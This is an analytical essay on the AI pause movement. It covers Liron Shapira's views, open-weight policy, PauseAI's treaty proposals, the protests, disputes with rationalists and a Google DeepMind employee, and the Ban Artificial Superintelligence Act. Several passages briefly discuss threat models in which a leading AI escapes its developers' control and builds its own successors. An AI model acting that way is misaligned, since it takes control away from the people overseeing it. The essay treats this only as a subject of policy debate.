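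The worry about concentrated power is stronger than the technical argument, and a pause could concentrate power further. Alexander says an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, and that open weights could determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". If governments froze development, the few companies with the best closed models would face no new competitor with a better one. They could raise prices or refuse customers, and governments could pressure them to cut people off. Dean Ball's fear of a "global governmental cartel" applies here. Shapira would accept much of this to avoid extinction, but he has not proposed any protection for users during a pause that might last indefinitely.

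Open models also help people defend themselves. The programmer antirez argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software will miss security bugs they could otherwise find, unless a company admits them to a special program. Attackers can find ways to use frontier models or retrain open ones for hacking. Restricting release could therefore hurt defenders more than attackers, at least while capable open models are in circulation. But this argument works better for software than for biology, because a maintainer can fix a bug in a day and nobody can produce and distribute a vaccine that fast.

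Outside researchers also need weights to study a model's inner workings or test whether the removal of a dangerous ability lasts. Stephen Casper defended similar work to Shapira. This need probably matters less to Shapira, who expects a different kind of AI to replace today's systems. But he would end a pause only once somebody understands superintelligence, and that would be harder to achieve if only the companies selling advanced models could study them.

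Several proposals fall between a ban and unlimited release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness based on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks, and finds no common standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish its weights. Anthropic also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. The law firm notes that a rich company could afford these tests more easily than a small open-source team.

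Shapira's distrust of alignment tests applies less here, because it is easier to test whether a model can help somebody hack a bank or make a pathogen than whether it is aligned. But users may find abilities that the testers missed. A company can then withdraw or restrict a closed model but not an open one, which is a good reason to require a wider safety margin before releasing an open model.

### Whether the lag gives time to prepare

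Alexander expects that open weights will eventually prove unsustainable, but he is neutral about banning them and would not put political effort into a ban now. He wrote a month after Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and over a hundred other companies had signed a letter supporting open weights. He knows of no AI safety organization that makes opposing open weights central to its work. A few want policies that would rule out open weights, but present this as collateral damage. Shapira's position is similar, since his pause would stop new open frontier models without singling them out.

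Alexander's argument about AI takeover in Astral Codex Ten depends on the lag between open and closed models. He says the best open model has trailed the closed frontier by about six months for several years. If the closed models are aligned, they will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare before an equally capable open model appears. He also expects defense to have the advantage after that, though he does not explain why.

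This depends on the closed models being aligned, which Shapira doubts. If a leading company's AI escapes control first, the less capable open models hardly matter. Shapira made a related point in his April answer, saying that a three-month lead could "turn into infinity" if the leading AI began building its own successors. In the scenario that worries him most, the danger therefore starts inside a closed company, and open weights add to it mainly by pushing that company to move faster.

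Alexander treats criminal misuse separately. He thinks governments rarely pay to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a small one, so he expects them to ban open models if criminals use them to steal billions of dollars. He makes the same argument about bioterrorism. He expects AI to make it twice as deadly before making it a thousand times deadlier, so a small attack should come first as a warning. He admits that such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no small attack before a much deadlier one.

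A ban after the first attack could also only stop the release of more dangerous models, since the model used in the attack would remain on thousands of private machines. Alexander's plan therefore depends on the warning coming from a model that could not cause a much larger disaster. Relying on that seems reasonable for hacking, where the damage is usually repairable, but much riskier for engineered diseases.

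The six-month lag exists because both groups keep advancing. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused while open developers continued, the open models would catch up in three to twelve months, on Shapira's own estimate. Their progress might slow without new frontier research to imitate, but they could still be trained on the outputs of the frozen models, which he would leave in use. Once they caught up, the most capable AI would be free to download, and there would be no stronger closed model in which to spot dangers first. Alexander says China produces the best open models, so this is also a version of the objection that China would not pause.

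Shapira wants all frontier developers to stop, which would prevent open models from overtaking closed ones. But a rule that bans only models better than today's best would still let open developers catch up, and within about a year anyone might be able to download a model as capable as Fable 5. MIRI's draft would slow this considerably, because its training limit is far below what Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Shapira has not said which kind of limit he wants.

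## What does he do to bring a pause about?

PauseAI (2024), the international campaign group that Shapira supports, wants governments to forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless somebody can guarantee their safety. It counts a model as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters, takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or would probably be more capable than GPT-4. Meta had already used nearly four times that many operations to train Llama 3.1, so the rule would have prevented most of the models that Shapira now wants to keep.

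PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Each release of a model and each training run above a certain size would need the agency's approval. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters, which is very low. Sixteen H100s could train a model that size on 20 billion tokens in about five hours, so the agency would have to review many university projects.

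PauseAI emphasizes a global halt, but it also thinks that individual countries, above all the United States, should pause now. It accepts that no country would keep up a pause for long while others continued developing AI. The objection about China therefore applies to this part of PauseAI's plan, though not to Shapira's plan.

PauseAI also considers what happens if superintelligence no longer needs a data center, a problem that Shapira raises but leaves open. It suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting progress in computer chips. A new method can fit in a short paper, so restrictions on publishing would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs.

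PauseAI US also wants an international treaty, but it works through American politics. Its founder, Holly Elmore, said in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) that she had expected the group to spend much of its time protesting outside AI companies, but that it now mostly helps voters talk to their elected representatives. She had just moved from San Francisco to Washington to be closer to that work.

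### His part in the movement

Shapira mainly gives the campaign publicity. He has had Elmore on Doom Debates at least four times, and he links to both groups in his episode notes. In January 2026 he also appeared on Steve Bannon's War Room, a right-wing political show, where, according to Doom Debates, he argued that survival requires a global wake-up call.

He has also protested. Elmore recalled him at demonstrations outside AI companies in San Francisco. In Shapira's live question session on March 25, 2026, *Liron’s 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC’s Datacenter Ban*, his producer Ori Nagel said Shapira had chanted at the Anthropic and OpenAI offices, and Shapira agreed. He does not appear to have given a speech at a protest or held a position in either group.

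He was in upstate New York during the largest of these protests, Stop the AI Race, so Nagel went instead. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported that nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Shapira put the crowd closer to 120, up from about 40 two years earlier, and called it a record. The speakers included Nate Soares and David Krueger.

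The marchers asked for less than Shapira does. In a clip he played, Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley, said they were asking each company only to promise that it would stop if all the others did. A company can make this promise without giving anything up immediately, and it would help a government trying to negotiate a pause.

Shapira may have more direct influence through grant funding. The Play Podcasts listing for an April 2026 episode describes him as a recommender for that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was giving away $20 million to $40 million. Recommenders advise the fund on which projects to support. The listing doesn't show which projects he favored.

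### The groundswell and the guests

Shapira expects politicians to follow voters on the issue. At Claire Berlinski's symposium in early 2026, he said he had heard from PauseAI US and another campaign group, ControlAI, that the elected representatives they met typically found the warnings plausible but said few constituents were calling about them. He concluded that campaigners had to create a groundswell of public concern, using the same methods that make people care about climate change or abortion.

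When Berlinski asked, Shapira said he had not spoken to his own representatives. When a viewer urged him that March to talk to Congress, he replied that doing so was "cool" but did not say he would.

Shapira's own method is his debate show, Doom Debates, which he calls "the long game". His model is Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast grew over six years into one where heads of AI companies feel honored to appear. Shapira wants his show to reach the same standing, so that leaders have to defend their views against somebody who disagrees. He had already hosted Dean Ball and Max Tegmark, but he said that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would not come until public pressure grew.

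He also hopes that viewers will change their minds along with people they admire. The YouTuber Destiny began his episode with a P(doom) below 1% and ended it at 5%.

The plan is partly circular, since he needs famous guests to build public pressure but can't get the most famous ones without it. He told the symposium that each episode drew only "a few thousand" views and needed about a hundred times as many. In March he said the show would probably have to reach a million subscribers to have much effect on P(doom). He gave it a 20% chance of reaching a million within a year, mostly because a famous guest or an AI disaster might suddenly bring in viewers. If it kept growing at the same rate, he expected it to have closer to 200,000.

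The audience has probably grown since, but by far less than a hundredfold. Doom Debates had over 20,000 hours of viewing on YouTube and 10,000 podcast downloads a month in September 2026, according to its fundraising page, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*. If the average viewer watches for 20 minutes, the YouTube hours amount to about 60,000 views a month, compared with the 40,000 Shapira reported about a year earlier. He estimates that Patel's podcast still has about 25 times the audience.

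The show's finances also depend on very few people. Viewers have given more than $250,000, but $200,000 of it came from one person. Most of the $150,000 annual budget pays Nagel's salary.

A larger audience might not produce the phone calls that representatives say they are waiting for. Shapira told the symposium that his wife and in-laws accept that P(doom) is pretty high but don't know what he wants them to do, since no candidate is talking about AI. If his own family doesn't act, persuading strangers through debates may not achieve much either. PauseAI US addresses this problem more directly by giving people who already agree something to do.

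### The quarrel with the rationalists

Shapira expected more help from his own community, the rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. Many of them have a high P(doom). In Doom Debates' *Are We A Circular Firing Squad?* (2025), Shapira and Elmore complained that LessWrong had been lukewarm about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* when the book came out that September. They said the site's leaders regarded any attempt to gather support for an important claim as "political fighting". As a result, they argued, people who think AI may well kill everyone go to work for AI companies instead of joining the movement for a pause. Shapira posted his own statement of support for the book on LessWrong.

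Nine months later he was more forgiving. He told Elmore that the LessWrong team saw the site as a place for new ideas, not promotion, and that it was their site to run. He also acknowledged that the book had done well without them and had reached members of Congress. That success weakens part of the original complaint, but it doesn't explain why people who fear extinction go to work on frontier AI.

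Elmore's answer is harsher than Shapira's. She thinks some of them want status and excitement, and she says so publicly about named people. Shapira values her moral arguments but objects to her guessing at people's motives, because the guesses may be wrong and distract from her better points. Elmore also suggested that AI developers might one day face something like the Nuremberg trials. Shapira replied that governments should make frontier development illegal, then punish only people who break that law.

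By then, Elmore was among the critics. She said MIRI had never supported PauseAI US and that Yudkowsky had told her he feared what she would do with power in his movement.

Shapira invited Elmore to criticize him as well, and offered the first criticisms himself. He uses Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and has gushed about it. He also owns shares in companies such as Google because he expects AI to create a lot of wealth before it causes a catastrophe. In March he had said that Anthropic had "the mandate of heaven", and added that Elmore would hate to hear him cheering like a sports fan.

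Elmore said that investing in AI was "really playing with fire" and morally corrupting. She also thought debates can make a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. More broadly, she criticized people who announce a high P(doom), insist on using the latest tools, and never act as if the danger were real. She included Shapira among them, but was gentler with him than with Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new model in detail. She accepted that her friendship with Shapira might have biased her.

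His shares give him a reason to oppose a pause, which would probably reduce their value. He campaigns for one anyway, which is some evidence that he is sincere. Elmore worries that the incentive will gradually weaken his resolve, and his fondness for the products could do the same.

### Do the protests help?

Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, think PauseAI's protests are premature. They argue that climate protesters could point to a scientific consensus, while experts still disagree about AI. They say demonstrators outside an AI company therefore look like eccentric prophets of doom, as Extinction Rebellion would have in the mid-19th century. Others object to protesters chanting that companies "suck" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is "reckless", because they think this makes work harder for people quietly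 negotiating AI policy.

Defenders answer that "reckless" is a mild word for a protest, and that the quieter work has produced no commitment to stop. Elmore says her early demonstrations, though small, got into the news and showed that somebody took the danger seriously enough to stand in the street. Politicians and company leaders now discuss a pause, which weakens the claim that the protests came too early but doesn't show that they caused the change. Shapira told the symposium that turnout had been very low, which he blamed on shy "nerds" who consider themselves above protesting.

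Critics also warn that PauseAI may ally with artists, environmentalists and other opponents of AI, and end up supporting policies that have little to do with extinction. This concern has some merit, since PauseAI's proposal includes a ban on training AI with copyrighted material, partly because it would slow development. Such a ban might help artists, but a company that could afford the licenses could still build something dangerous.

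Shapira faced the same choice in March, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a moratorium on new data centers. Nagel thought the proposal was mostly about protecting jobs. Shapira disliked several of the reasons people give for such measures, including water use. He said a treaty should stop everyone from building the data centers, because a halt in one place was not a coherent strategy. But he praised Sanders for treating AI as frightening and for consulting experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

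### The dispute over a meme

By the summer of 2026, Shapira saw Hassabis as an important potential ally. At Davos in January, a Bloomberg interviewer had asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would join. "I think so," he replied, adding that a slightly slower pace might be good but that coordination was hard. On July 25, roon, the OpenAI employee who had debated Shapira in 2024, wrote that if a global slowdown in capabilities could be coordinated, he would "likely press that magic button".

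Sébastien Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, replied to roon with a cartoon. Two days later, Shapira described it as showing figures in PauseAI and LessWrong hats coming through an open door and saying "We must pause", while a grinning character in another panel points a rifle towards them. Shapira took the gunman to be Krier. When Shapira and Elmore complained, Krier made his account private but, according to Shapira, left the post up.

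Shapira's policy complaint was that nobody could now tell whether Hassabis spoke for his company. He wanted Google DeepMind to clarify its position publicly, which fits his theory that leaders should have to answer for their views on extinction. He called Krier's post a fireable offense but said he was not campaigning to have him fired.

But Shapira overstated the contradiction. Hassabis had given a tentative answer about a hypothetical agreement, and a person can support that agreement while mocking the people who campaign for it. Shapira also counted an old promise in OpenAI's charter as support for something like a pause. But OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another project that was close to building AGI safely and to help it instead, so development would have continued.

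He also complained that the cartoon could look like a threat. He accepted that Krier probably meant no harm, but said a senior official has to consider readers who miss the joke or are mentally unwell. He claimed that such images raise people's likelihood of committing violence from 0.13% to 0.14%. He offered no evidence for these figures and probably meant them as an illustration.

John Alioto had told Shapira something similar that spring about Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centers. If a cartoon can push an unstable reader towards violence, talk of bombing data centers to save humanity might do so too. Shapira anticipated the comparison and said that anyone who wants an enforceable treaty has to explain how governments would enforce it, whereas Krier's rifle was gratuitous. He called it bad faith to accuse pause supporters of inspiring terrorism because they mention airstrikes.

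The distinction is reasonable, but it concerns whether the risk is worth taking, not whether the risk exists. Proposing a treaty has a serious purpose that a joke lacks, and a government would carry out the airstrikes, while the cartoon shows one person aiming at campaigners. Shapira's position is consistent if he admits that his own side's language may also slightly raise the odds of violence and argues that clarity is worth that risk. But he can't also dismiss everyone who points out the risk as acting in bad faith, since he judged Krier by the same standard. He takes the danger seriously in practice, and says he removes anything from his show that might sound like a call for violence. PauseAI US also turns away protest signs that show blood.

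### How far politics has moved

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes well beyond Sanders's moratorium on data centers. Congress has not passed the bill.

The bill is much closer to what Shapira wants than the data-center moratorium was, but an American law alone could not stop developers in China.

There is no good evidence that Shapira caused any of this. Elmore thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* clearly affected Sanders, and Nagel pointed to Sanders's meetings with experts.

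Elmore told Shapira in 2026 that 60 to 80% of the public supports PauseAI US's positions, depending on the question. But much of the public's worry about AI is about jobs. At the press conference that Shapira watched on his March livestream, Sanders cited a poll in which 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. Shapira said that people spend more time worrying about their jobs than about extinction, so voters who back Sanders may not want the treaty that Shapira wants.

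PauseAI was already citing polls in 2024 in which 64 to 69% of Americans favored a pause, but few of those people had been calling their representatives.
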